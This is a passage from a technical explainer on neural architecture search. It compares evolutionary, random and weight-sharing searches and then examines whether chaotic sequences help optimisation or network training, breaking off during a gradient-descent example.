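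The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, also did well on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 87 million weights, it classified 82.8% correctly, compared with 82.7% for the reinforcement learning design at a similar size and 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in Real and colleagues' comparison. When they enlarged it to 469 million weights, it set a record of 83.9%. It is hard to tell how much the search contributed to that record, because they had no other design of that size to compare it with.

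### How far random search gets

If we rank every design in a space from best (0) to worst (1), a random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that line. On average, *k* draws divide the line into *k* + 1 equal gaps, so the best draw is expected at 1/(*k* + 1), or roughly the top 100/*k* per cent. That is the top 0.1% for a thousand draws and the top 0.005% for 20,000. The expected rank doesn't depend on the size of the space, so it is the same for a thousand draws from a million designs as for a thousand draws from 10³⁰.

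These figures are averages. A thousand random draws have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one design from the top 0.1%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 draws. The calculation also assumes that scores are exact. If the scores are noisy, the best of many is partly due to luck.

Reaching the top 0.1% is enough if designs there are nearly as good as the best. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, which also consists of cells. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the top 1% begins at about 97.57% and the top 0.1% at about 97.74%. Going from a hundred draws to a thousand would therefore gain less than 0.2 percentage points,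 so a clever search has little room to do better in a space like this.

The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) notes that random search can find any good design given enough computation, but that other methods have proved more efficient. How much more efficient they are depends on the search space and on how much computation it takes to score a candidate.

### Cheaper scores and wrong rankings

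Few research groups can use 75,600 GPU-hours for one run. One way to reduce the computation is to use a proxy, a quicker measurement that stands in for full training, such as the accuracy of a smaller network or of one trained only briefly. Another is weight sharing, in which the researcher builds one large network that contains every option in the search space, so that each design is a path through it. Each training step updates the weights along a different path. The search can then score any design by running its path with the existing weights.

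*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimates the computation needed to get one score on two standard tasks, predicting text from the Penn Treebank and classifying CIFAR-10 images.

| How the search scores a design | Penn Treebank | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 12 GPU-hours | 4 GPU-hours |
| Training that stops early for poor designs | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
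| Shared weights | 0.2 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

Proxy scores, such as those from brief training, can rank designs in the wrong order. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS four times and trained the four resulting designs, the one that led after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600, and the eventual best had been third. Brief training ranks designs more reliably when they differ more. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared rankings from short and longer training, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was 0.904 for 20 random designs and 0.734 for 20 that a trained search had proposed. The proposed designs scored higher and were probably closer together in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Proxies therefore seem better at removing bad designs than at choosing among the best.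 Real and colleagues allowed for this by fully training about 20 of the top designs from each run.

Another problem with weight sharing is that each shared weight is a compromise between many designs. Suppose a filter in the third layer works well only after one operation in the second. The filter will have trained mostly on the output of other operations, so the design that combines the two will score worse than it would with its own weights. More options also mean less training for each. With six options per layer, each gets about a sixth of the updates, and with 252, less than 0.5%.

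Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, criticised judging a search only by its final network, which doesn't show whether the search itself was effective. When they tested the search phase separately, they found that weight sharing degraded the ranking of candidate networks so much that it no longer reflected true performance. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that shared-weight rankings did correlate with the true one, but the design they put first was actually about 15th to 19th. Even decent correlations may not help much. Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020), in *To Share or Not To Share*, found them on NAS-Bench-101, yet weight sharing rarely improved significantly on plain random search.

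### Random search with the same savings

Random search can also use scores that take little compute. The DARTS researchers had compared their method with 8 random designs for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about the same computation as DARTS and let it stop poor designs early. Every design trained for one pass through the data, the best quarter continued for four times as long, and so on up to 300 passes. Random search could then try more than 300 designs for text and more than 700 for images. They also tested random search with weight sharing, which trains the shared weights on random paths and then picks the best of several thousand random designs.

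| Search | Penn Treebank, perplexity | CIFAR-10, average error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search in the DARTS study | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better in both columns. DARTS lost most of its lead over random search once random search got a comparable budget. The perplexity of 55.5 was partly luck, since a second run with different seeds reached only 56.5. On images, six runs with shared weights averaged 2.92% error, slightly worse than DARTS. A hand-designed network beat all of these searches on text, with a perplexity of 54.4.

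DARTS searches by gradient, so this result doesn't contradict the win for evolution in Real and colleagues' experiments. Li and Talwalkar do object that random search with early stopping would have needed much less compute there. The objection is fair for a practitioner choosing a method, but evolution could also stop poor designs early. They list an evolved design with a CIFAR-10 error of 2.55% that took 3,150 GPU-days to find, about 325 times as many as their random search with shared weights. That design came from a different search space, so its advantage over random search may not be due to evolution.

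Yu and colleagues also found that the leading searches of the time did no better on average than choosing designs at random. Yang and colleagues tested eight published searches on five image datasets. For each search and dataset, they trained eight designs from the search and eight random designs from the same space, all with the same procedure. The searches beat the random average in 27 of 40 comparisons and lost in 13, and their biggest gain was 2.87%. This was an easy test because it compared the searches with the average random design, not the best of several. NSGANET, the evolutionary method in the group, had the highest average gain, at about 1%, although it lost on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence for evolution because each comparison used so few networks.

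The training procedure affected accuracy more than the search method did. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs and trained them with different sets of standard tricks, such as altering the training images and training for longer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by more than three percentage points between the simplest and most elaborate training, while the largest gain from any search was 0.69 points. They also trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds. Only about 74% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. A published lead of a few tenths of a point from a single run could therefore come from the training procedure or the seed.

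### Networks with random wiring

In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) wired networks at random instead of searching for a design. Their most successful method arranges 32 nodes in a ring, connects each one to its two nearest neighbours on either side, then redirects each connection to a random node with a probability of 75%. Data flows from lower-numbered nodes to higher-numbered ones. Each node adds up its inputs with learned weights, applies the same type of convolution and sends the result along all its outgoing connections. A full network consists of several of these random graphs in sequence.

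Xie and colleagues generated five networks this way and reported the average accuracy of all five. On ImageNet, the networks averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used hand-designed network that needs about as much computation. Among smaller networks, random wiring averaged 74.7%. That was better than DARTS (73.1%), the best NASNet design (74.0%) and two evolved designs (74.0% and 74.5%), but worse than a third evolved design (75.7%).

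People chose the recipe, the operation at each node and the overall outline, so this result is less favourable to randomness than it sounds. Changing the recipe could lower average accuracy by about three points, whereas networks from the same recipe typically varied by only 0.2 to 0.4. Xie and colleagues suggest that random search also does well in cell-based spaces because the people who wrote the rules had already excluded most bad designs. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) removes connections from randomly wired networks in a study of chest X-rays.

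### When good designs are rare

If random search succeeds because people have filled the space with good designs, it should do worse when they include more bad ones. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three spaces of increasing size, using TuNAS, a method that combines reinforcement learning with weight sharing. All networks had to run at a set speed, and random search counted only designs that did. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet validation images.

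| Number of designs | One random design | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

One TuNAS search takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs. Even with roughly ten times that compute, random search was 0.7 points behind TuNAS in the smallest space and 1.7 points behind in the largest. The gap widens because the larger spaces contain a greater share of poor designs, as the falling accuracy of a single random design shows, and not directly because they contain more designs. Drawing 250 designs reaches the top 0.4% of a space of any size, but in the larger spaces the top 0.4% is further below the best design. The results also show that weight sharing can guide a search well when it is implemented carefully. TuNAS, for example, lets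 similar options use the same weights, so each weight gets more training.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran a more extreme test in *AutoML-Zero*, this time with evolution. They searched for complete learning algorithms instead of layouts of ready-made layers. Each candidate is a program with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer. The instructions are 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. The search space contains no ready-made layers, gradients or backpropagation. The search uses regularized evolution, with mutations that insert, remove or alter instructions.

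Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs are by running a long random search on simple tasks, in a search space they had restricted to make success possible. For linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), only one program in 10⁷ did better than a standard hand-written method, so random search needs about ten million draws for each success. Evolution was five times as efficient, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. These figures understate evolution's performance because they counted at most one success per run. On data that required a small neural network, only evolution found a solution.

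Evolution can do better than random search because it can build on partial success. Suppose a program needs four correct instructions, each from a list of 50. Random search gets all four right once in 50⁴ = 6.25 million draws on average. If each correct instruction raises the score by itself, a search that changes one instruction at a time and keeps every improvement needs only about 400 attempts on average. But if the score stays at zero until all four are correct, evolution loses this advantage because it has no partial success to select. Real and colleagues credit such partial successes for evolution's lead over random search in the space they searched.

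Evolution produced different kinds of programs depending on the number of tasks. With a single task, it produced a program with the right prediction formula and that task's weights stored in it. With 100 tasks that each needed different weights, it produced a program that learns its weights by backpropagation. In a larger experiment, 10,000 processes started from empty programs and searched on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The best program classified 84.1% of unseen test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network. This accuracy is far below that of modern image classifiers, partly because programs in the search space could not express convolutions.

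Real and colleagues then started from a working network and changed the conditions. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved the well-known technique of shrinking the learning rate (the size of the training steps) over time. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs began to calculate the learning rate from the average of the weights, compared with none of the 30 comparison runs. The difference was clearly not due to chance, but Real and colleagues do not know why this method helps.

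### Where evolutionary search is used now

Older forms of evolution remain in use, though searches in which a language model proposes the changes now receive much of the attention. The older forms suit problems with several goals, such as finding a network that is both accurate and fast on a particular chip. An early example was AmoebaNet-D, which won a competition for the lowest cost of training an ImageNet classifier to a set accuracy. It cost $49.30 to train, 16% better than the runner-up. Real and colleagues had evolved an earlier version and then altered it by hand, so evolution deserves only part of the credit.

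*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) uses the same age-based algorithm to design small hybrid language models, which mix different kinds of layers. In each round, the search mutates and scores ten designs. It estimates speed from a table of timings measured in advance, and quality from the perplexity after a short training run on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), which takes 32 GPUs about two hours. At that rate, a thousand random draws would take about 64,000 GPU-hours, so even a modestly more efficient search saves a lot of money. *DASH* (2026) instead uses a gradient method to search for hybrid attention designs, reportedly in minutes on a single GPU.

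*LLMForge* (2026) designs language models for phones and other small devices with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that optimizes for several goals at once. The algorithm keeps every design that no other design matches or beats on all goals. For example, it would keep both a model with an error of 3.0 that responds in 20 milliseconds and one with an error of 2.8 that takes 30 milliseconds. It would drop a model with an error of 3.1 that takes 25 milliseconds, because the first model is better on both measures. A second neural network predicts the quality of candidates, which avoids training each one but adds another possible source of wrong rankings. The search can retrain this network as it runs.

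Some of these searches start from designs that aren't all random. The initial population in *Nemotron-Flash* includes chosen designs as well as random ones. The evolutionary phase in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* begins with one seed design, ten slightly mutated copies of it and five random designs. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the final designs' quality came from evolution rather than from the starting designs.

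The training procedure can also make the comparison harder to interpret, as Yang and colleagues showed. *LLMForge* controls for this by training its four hand-designed rivals from scratch with the same recipe as its own candidates, so any lead over them has to come from the architecture. That lead could still be due to the options people put into the search space rather than to evolution. Separating the two requires a random search of the same space on the same budget.

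## Does chaos search better than ordinary random numbers?

An evolutionary search relies on chance as well as on scores, and how well it works depends partly on how much randomness it uses. Some researchers claim that the source of the randomness also matters, and that searches find better solutions with chaotic numbers than with the usual pseudo-random ones.

### How much randomness does a search need?

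The mutation rate sets how much children differ from their parents. In *Evolutionary-Neural Hybrid Agents for Architecture Search* (2018), it is a probability that applies separately to each choice in a design, such as the operation in one layer. At a rate of 0, each child is a copy of its parent. At a rate of 1, the search redraws every choice regardless of the parent, which is the same as random search if all options are equally likely.

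Suppose a design consists of 20 choices with eight options each, and the only way to improve it is to change two specific choices to specific options at once. Changing only one lowers the score, so a search that changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave this design. The table shows the chance that a child has the right two changes and no others.

| Mutation rate | Chance per child |
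|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 750,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 8 million |
| 100% | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

A low mutation rate seldom changes both choices, and a high rate usually spoils some of the other 18. Many mutation operators rely on looking for better designs close to existing ones, which *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls locality, and a high rate makes changes too large for that. The best rate in the example is about 11%, but in a real search nobody knows in advance how many choices have to change together.

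One answer is to start with a lot of randomness and reduce it over time. Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of hot metal, keeps a single design and proposes small changes to it. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a worse design with probability e^(−d/T), where d is the drop in score and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For a drop of two points, the probability is 61% at T = 4, 14% at T = 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.2. The search can therefore escape from a poor region early on and later settle on the best design nearby. If the temperature falls too quickly, the search gets stuck, as it would with too little mutation.

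A search can also use heavy mutation only at the start. *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) creates each member of the first population by applying about 1,000 random mutations to a trivial network. Hardly anything of the trivial network survives, so this works much like drawing designs at random. Evolution then continues from these designs with ordinary mutation.

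### The logistic map

The best-known chaotic map is the logistic map, which turns a number z between 0 and 1 into 4z(1 − z). If z starts at 0.2, the next value is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the one after that is 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. The table shows two sequences that start at almost the same point.

| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.2001 | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
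| 2 | 0.9216 | 0.9213 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.74 |

After 13 steps, one sequence is close to 0 and the other is close to three quarters. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly such sequences separate on average, is easy to work out for this map. Any z between 0 and 1 is the squared sine of some angle θ. Richter (2026), in *Is Chaotic Dynamics Enhancing Particle Swarm Optimization?*, uses this to rewrite the map:

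> 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle and so doubles the gap between two nearby angles. The Lyapunov exponent is the average natural logarithm of this growth factor, so here it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap between the values of z grows less evenly but at the same average rate. Thirteen doublings turn 0.0001 into 0.82, close to the last gap in the table.

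The map produces values near 0 and 1 more often than values in between. This is because the angles cover the range from 0 to 90 degrees evenly in the long run, but their squared sine changes slowly near both ends of that range. The distribution is U-shaped, with density 1/(π√(z(1 − z))). About 41% of values are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for a generator that spreads its numbers evenly.

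This matters when a search uses the numbers. Suppose a program mutates a gene whenever the next number is below 0.03. It mutates 3% of genes with an ordinary generator but 11% with the logistic map. The mutations also come in bursts. Half of all values below 0.03 are followed by another, because doubling a very small angle often gives another very small angle.

Replacing the generator with the logistic map therefore changes both how often each value occurs and the order of the values. Only the order is specific to chaos, because an ordinary generator can also produce numbers with a U-shaped distribution.

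### The claim that chaos helps

Caponetto, Fortuna and colleagues (2003), in *Chaotic sequences to improve the performance of evolutionary algorithms*, replaced the random number generator with chaotic sequences in every phase of an evolutionary algorithm. They reported that some chaotic sequences always improved some of their performance measures, and confirmed the improvements with t-tests. This is a weaker claim than the title suggests, because testing several sequences on several measures gives many chances to find an improvement. They also found that evolutionary algorithms can be extremely sensitive to the choice of random number generator. If so, a difference between a chaotic sequence and one ordinary generator may not be due to chaos.

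The largest of these experiments is by Zelinka, Diep and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of chaotic dynamics on the performance of metaheuristic optimization algorithms*. They replaced the pseudo-random numbers in ten search algorithms with values from the logistic map. Each algorithm searched for the lowest point of 55 mathematical functions with ten inputs each. It ran 51 times on each function, with up to 100,000 evaluations per run. The researchers used a statistical test at the 5% level to classify each comparison as a win, loss or tie for the chaotic version. Adding up their results for the full-precision map gives these totals for nine of the algorithms.

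| Algorithm | Chaos won | Tied | Chaos lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural algorithm | 47 | 2 | 6 |
| Ant colony | 39 | 6 | 10 |
| Self-organizing migration | 36 | 11 | 8 |
| Grey wolf | 31 | 21 | 3 |
| Bee colony | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| Firefly | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Particle swarm | 17 | 33 | 5 |
| Firefly and particle swarm hybrid | 11 | 35 | 9 |
| Whale | 11 | 44 | 0 |

Chaos did better in 240 of these 495 comparisons and worse in 62. That is far too large a gap to be luck, but the effect was very uneven. The grey wolf algorithm did better with chaos on all 30 functions from one test collection, but on only one of 25 from two similar collections. For the tenth algorithm, differential evolution, the result depended on the population size. On 30 functions, chaos did better on three and worse on 16 with a population of 50, but better on 23 and worse on one with a population of 500.

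Zelinka and colleagues also tested whether the numbers had to be chaotic. They cut the calculation to a few decimal places, which forces the map into a repeating cycle. With one decimal place, it repeats 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Very short cycles made the algorithms worse, but from about six decimal places, many did better with the repeating numbers than with pseudo-random ones. Cycles at that precision contained between 143 and 481 numbers, so a run of 100,000 evaluations must have gone through the same cycle more than 200 times.

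They conclude that evolutionary algorithms probably do not need randomness. The result also counts against the claim about chaos, because a sequence that repeats every few hundred numbers is not chaotic. Whatever helped these algorithms was still present without chaos. The U-shaped distribution is an obvious candidate, because a long enough cycle roughly preserves it.

### The distribution changed too

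Zelinka and colleagues state that they did not analyse the distribution of the numbers, but it did cause them a problem. Some algorithms use whole numbers to pick members of the population, and scaling the logistic map's output to the required range worked badly. With six members, this would pick the first or last member 54% of the time instead of 33%. They fixed this by scaling the values to a much larger range, dividing by the population size and using the remainder, which makes the picks far more even. The algorithms also used bell-curve numbers, and Zelinka and colleagues reported better performance when they replaced every type of random number than when they replaced only one. So chaos was only one of several differences between the two versions of each algorithm.

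The same problem affects experiments that use chaos only for the starting population. Fuertes, Vargas and colleagues (2019), in *Chaotic Genetic Algorithm and The Effects of Entropy in Performance Optimization*, generated starting populations with eight chaotic systems and compared them with populations drawn from a bell curve. They ran 50,000 tests for each combination of generator and function. Overall, the chaotic populations led to better solutions, and the logistic map did best. But they also measured each population's entropy, which is higher when values spread more evenly over the possible range. The logistic map's populations had an entropy of 6 to 7, compared with 1.5 to 3 for the bell curve. Two of the chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler, had the same low entropy as the bell curve and led to similar solutions, so spread explains the results better than chaos does. Using chaotic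 maps for mutation as well did not significantly improve the results.

An architecture search can get a varied starting population without chaos. *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) describes a search for networks that classify pathology images. In a randomly drawn population, each network was on average 50% similar to at least one other. Choosing the starting population for variety gave consistently better results than both random search and evolution from a random start.

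### Matching the distributions

Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing chaotic numbers with pseudo-random numbers that have the same distribution. Skanderova and Fabian (2014) tried this in *Study of the Influence of the Number Normalization Scheme* with differential evolution, which creates new candidates by adding the difference between two members of the population to a third. They used two chaotic maps whose values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and three methods of scaling the values back into that range. Each method gives a different distribution, so they reshaped the output of an ordinary pseudo-random generator to match each one.

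For each type of number, they counted how often each way of scaling led to the fastest search. The best results were statistically equal for chaotic and reshaped random numbers in three of four cases, and they concluded that the order of the numbers was of secondary importance. This evidence is indirect because they compared the scalings with one another instead of directly comparing search speed with chaotic and random numbers. In one of the exceptions, a function with ten inputs, a particular scaling was fastest in 82% of runs with chaotic numbers but only 8% with reshaped random ones.

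Nörenberg and Richter (2023), in *Do Random and Chaotic Sequences Really Cause Different PSO Performance?*, made a direct comparison using particle swarm optimization (PSO). In this method, each candidate is a point, called a particle, that moves around the search space. Its next move is

> v_new = wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

Here x is the particle's position, v is its last move, p is the best position it has found, and g is the best position any particle has found. The constants were w = 0.79 and c₁ = c₂ = 1.49. The random or chaotic numbers, r₁ and r₂, directly determine how far the particle moves.

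For example, a particle might be at rest at 2, with p = 3 and g = 5. If both random numbers are 0.5, it moves 2.98 and lands at 4.98, close to the best known position. If both are close to 0, it hardly moves. If both are close to 1, it moves almost 6 and overshoots to nearly 8. Numbers from a U-shaped distribution make these very small and very large moves more common, while numbers from a bell curve keep particles closer to the region between the positions already found. Which is better depends on the function.

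Nörenberg and Richter tested three chaotic maps and four random distributions on 15 functions, with 1,000 runs for each combination. One of the random distributions had the same U shape as the distribution of the logistic map's values. The logistic map's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the matched random numbers on 12 functions, better on two and worse on one. Repeating the matched random test with new draws gave results indistinguishable from the first set on 14 functions.

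Sequences with different distributions differed more in their results, even when both were chaotic. The logistic map was indistinguishable from two other chaotic maps, the cubic and the bellows, on only nine and eight functions respectively. The choice of map could also have led to the conclusion that chaos was better than random numbers or that it was worse. Against all four random distributions, the cubic map had 22 wins and 11 losses, while the bellows map had 14 wins and 22 losses.

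These results don't rule out that the order of the numbers has an effect. If there were no real difference and the 15 tests were independent, three or more significant results would occur only about 4% of the time. But the tests are not fully independent, because nine of them use the same three functions with different numbers of inputs.

### How large is the remaining effect?

Richter later looked for this remaining effect using two families of chaotic maps. The first, which includes the logistic map, always gives numbers with a U-shaped distribution. The second, the skew tent maps, always gives evenly distributed numbers. Within each family, a parameter changes how chaotic the map is without changing the distribution. Richter compared several settings of each with matched pseudo-random numbers on 24 standard test functions, with 10, 30 and 50 inputs. Each function had three variants, with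 15 runs per variant and 10,000 evaluations per run.

The score is the share of preset accuracy targets the search has reached, averaged over the whole run, so faster and more accurate searches score higher. A perfect score would be 1.

| Numbers | 10 inputs | 30 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, logistic map | 0.699 | 0.279 | 0.187 |
| U-shaped, best chaotic setting | 0.735 | 0.370 | 0.222 |
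| U-shaped, pseudo-random | 0.736 | 0.363 | 0.218 |
| Even, worst chaotic setting | 0.745 | 0.567 | 0.441 |
| Even, best chaotic setting | 0.780 | 0.612 | 0.496 |
| Even, pseudo-random | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.461 |

The distribution of the numbers affects the score more than whether they are chaotic or random. With 30 inputs, switching from U-shaped to even pseudo-random numbers raises the score from 0.363 to 0.587, and the best chaotic setting scores only 0.025 higher than that. The logistic map, the usual choice in this literature, scores below the matched random numbers in all three columns and far below ordinary, evenly distributed ones. Zelinka and colleagues had found that the logistic map helped their particle swarm more often than it hurt. They used a different version of the algorithm and ten times as many evaluations, so the map's effect seems to depend heavily on such details.

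None of the differences between chaotic and matched random numbers was statistically significant, and Richter concludes that chaos has no general or consistent advantage. That conclusion is sound, but the best settings probably did help on these 24 functions. When Richter ran the logistic map twice, under two equivalent formulas, the average scores differed by no more than about 0.0015, much less than the gain of 0.025. The confidence intervals seem to be wide mainly because some functions are far harder than others. There is little reason to expect the same gain on other functions, and picking the best of seven settings after seeing the results also exaggerates the benefit of chaos.

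Chaotic numbers looked better when the budget was small. Between 20 and 200 evaluations, the skew tent map with its parameter at 0.9 scored 0.626 with 10 inputs, compared with 0.558 for evenly distributed pseudo-random numbers. With 30 inputs, the scores were 0.344 and 0.271. These differences were not statistically significant either. Over the full 10,000 evaluations, the same setting did worse than pseudo-random numbers.

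This setting was also the least chaotic in its family, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33. The most chaotic setting, with the parameter at 0.5, has an exponent of ln 2, the same as the logistic map, and did worse than pseudo-random numbers at small budgets. With the parameter at 0.9, the map divides any value below 0.9 by 0.9, so a sequence starting at 0.5 climbs slowly through 0.56, 0.62, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.85 to 0.94 before dropping to 0.59. A particle that gets a large number in one round will usually get another in the next. Richter suggests that the map's fixed pattern steers the early search in particular directions and that this effect wears off later. If so, the early gain comes from numbers that change slowly and predictably, which is almost the opposite of what people usually mean by adding chaos.

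### Does any of this apply to architecture search?

These comparisons all tested chaotic and random numbers on mathematical functions, and the most careful ones used particle swarms. A brief literature search found no controlled study of chaotic numbers in architecture search, though one may exist.

The particle swarm results may not carry over to regularized evolution. In a particle swarm, every number directly sets the length of a move, while regularized evolution, as Real and colleagues designed it, mostly uses the numbers to pick items from lists. Richter expects the source of the numbers to have a subtler effect on mutation and selection than on particle swarms, but has not tested this.

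Carelessly replacing random numbers with chaotic ones could still harm a search. Suppose a search used the logistic map to choose among eight operations by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into eight equal parts. It would choose the first and last operations about 23% of the time each, instead of 12.5%, only because of the order in which a programmer happened to list them. If those two operations were good, the search would improve, and researchers might wrongly attribute the improvement to chaos.

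If some mutations are more useful than others, it makes more sense to favour them explicitly. The search in *Evolutionary-Neural Hybrid Agents for Architecture Search* starts with uniformly random mutations, and a neural network then learns which changes to make more likely. This also alters the distribution, but based on the scores of earlier designs.

The gains at small budgets are the most relevant to architecture search, where a search may test only a few hundred designs. To check whether they carry over, researchers could run the same evolutionary search thousands of times using the tabulated results in NAS-Bench-101. This would take little compute because they wouldn't have to train any networks. They would need to choose the chaotic map before seeing the results and change only the source of the numbers, keeping the distribution the same.

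## What does chaos do inside a network's training?

Chaos can also affect how a network's weights are trained once its architecture is fixed. Some researchers add a chaotic signal to the network, while others raise the learning rate until training becomes chaotic on its own. A separate theory concerns whether signals behave chaotically as they pass through the layers of an untrained network. Of these three ideas, only this theory helps to choose a design.

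### Chaos in a network that doesn't learn

*Chaotic Simulated Annealing by A Neural Network Model with Transient Chaos* (Chen and Aihara, 1995) uses a Hopfield network, whose neurons keep updating one another until their outputs stop changing. The final outputs represent the answer to a problem, such as the shortest round trip through ten cities. The network for that problem has 100 neurons, one for each combination of a city and a position in the route. The distances between the cities determine its weights, so it needs no training.

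An ordinary Hopfield network often settles on a route that isn't the shortest. Chen and Aihara gave each neuron negative feedback, so that a high output pushes the neuron down at the next step. Strong feedback makes the neuron overshoot repeatedly, and its output becomes chaotic. The feedback shrinks by a fixed percentage per step, so the chaos dies out and the network settles. This resembles simulated annealing, with feedback strength in place of temperature.

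When the feedback shrank by 0.5% per step, 99.9% of runs found the shortest ten-city route, after 234 steps on average. Ordinary Hopfield networks found it in fewer than 37% of runs. Simulated annealing found it in 92% and needed 58,700 steps, but Chen and Aihara had lowered its temperature 125 times as slowly and reported only that one schedule, so we can't conclude much about chaos from the difference in speed. The problem is also tiny, with only 181,440 possible routes. With 48 cities, the chaotic network found the best route in 5% of runs and a near-optimal one in 84%. Chen and Aihara mention that a standard method, the Lin-Kernighan algorithm, comes within 2% of the best route for up to 50,000 cities.

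Random noise may work as well as chaos here. In *Performance of Chaos and Burst Noises Injected to the Hopfield NN*, Uwate, Nishio and colleagues (2004) tested intermittent chaos, in which calm stretches alternate with bursts, and found that random noise with a similar pattern performed about as well. In *Markov Chain Modeling of Intermittency Chaos and Its Application to Hopfield NN*, Uwate, Nishio and Ushida imitated the chaos with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends on the current one, and again got similar results. The order of the numbers may well matter in these networks, but a random process can also produce a useful order.

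### Adding chaos to training

In *Injecting Chaos in Feedforward Neural Networks*, Ahmed, Shahjahan and Murase (2011) trained networks with chaos added to the weights and to a number that sets the steepness of each neuron's response. They tested this on small datasets about heart disease, glass, breast cancer and diabetes, and on predicting a time series. They reported faster training and better results on new data than with standard backpropagation, an adaptive neuron model or noise injection.

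Injected noise is the right control only if it matches the chaos in size and distribution, and the abstract doesn't report whether it did. A 2022 master's thesis, *Adaptive chaotic injection to reduce overfitting in artificial neural networks*, similarly reports faster training than with Gaussian noise or dropout (randomly switching off neurons) on three datasets, but its abstract doesn't show that the disturbances were equally large.

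*Deterministic convergence of chaos injection-based gradient method for training feedforward neural networks* proves that, under mild conditions, training still converges when a chaotic sequence is added to the weight updates. It does not prove that adding the sequence leads to better weights.

The largest experiments are by Wang, Tao and Chen (2024), in *Brain-inspired chaotic spiking backpropagation*. They trained spiking networks, whose neurons send either a pulse or nothing, and adapted Chen and Aihara's feedback to act on the weights. For a single weight *w* with a constant input of 1, and ignoring the task itself, their rule becomes

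> w_new = w + a(0.65 − h), where h = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

Here *a* is the strength of the feedback. At *a* = 1, the weight moves smoothly to about 0.62, where h = 0.65. At *a* = 20, it jumps from 0 to 3.0, then to −3.1, then to 9.0, because each correction is far too large. In this simplified case, the weight stops settling once *a* exceeds about 8.8. Wang and colleagues prove that strong enough feedback produces chaos in their networks. They then reduce the feedback during training until only ordinary gradient descent remains.

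The method raised accuracy on all four image benchmarks. The smallest gain was 0.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 63.4% for one network on ImageNet. The largest was 8.7 points, from 64.8% to 73.5% on DVS-CIFAR10, a set of recordings from a camera that registers changes in brightness. The largest gain probably overstates the benefit, because when Wang and colleagues tried four other ranges of starting weights on DVS-CIFAR10, average accuracy was 66% to 69% without the chaotic feedback and 69% to 70% with it.

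It is also unclear whether chaos caused the gains. The feedback pulls each neuron's average input towards a middle value, which helps neurons that are stuck always on or always off to learn again. Wang and colleagues mention this effect. When they used a logistic map instead, learning became much worse, which they take as evidence for biologically plausible chaos. But a logistic map doesn't pull neurons back from these extremes, which could also explain why it failed. Their main comparisons don't include ordinary noise of equal size.

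### When gradient descent overshoots

Training can become chaotic without any added signal. Take the loss (*w* − 3)² from the first section, with gradient descent starting at *w* = 1.

| Learning rate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.98 | approaches 3 steadily |
| 0.9 | 4.60 | 1.72 | 4.02 | overshoots, but gets closer |
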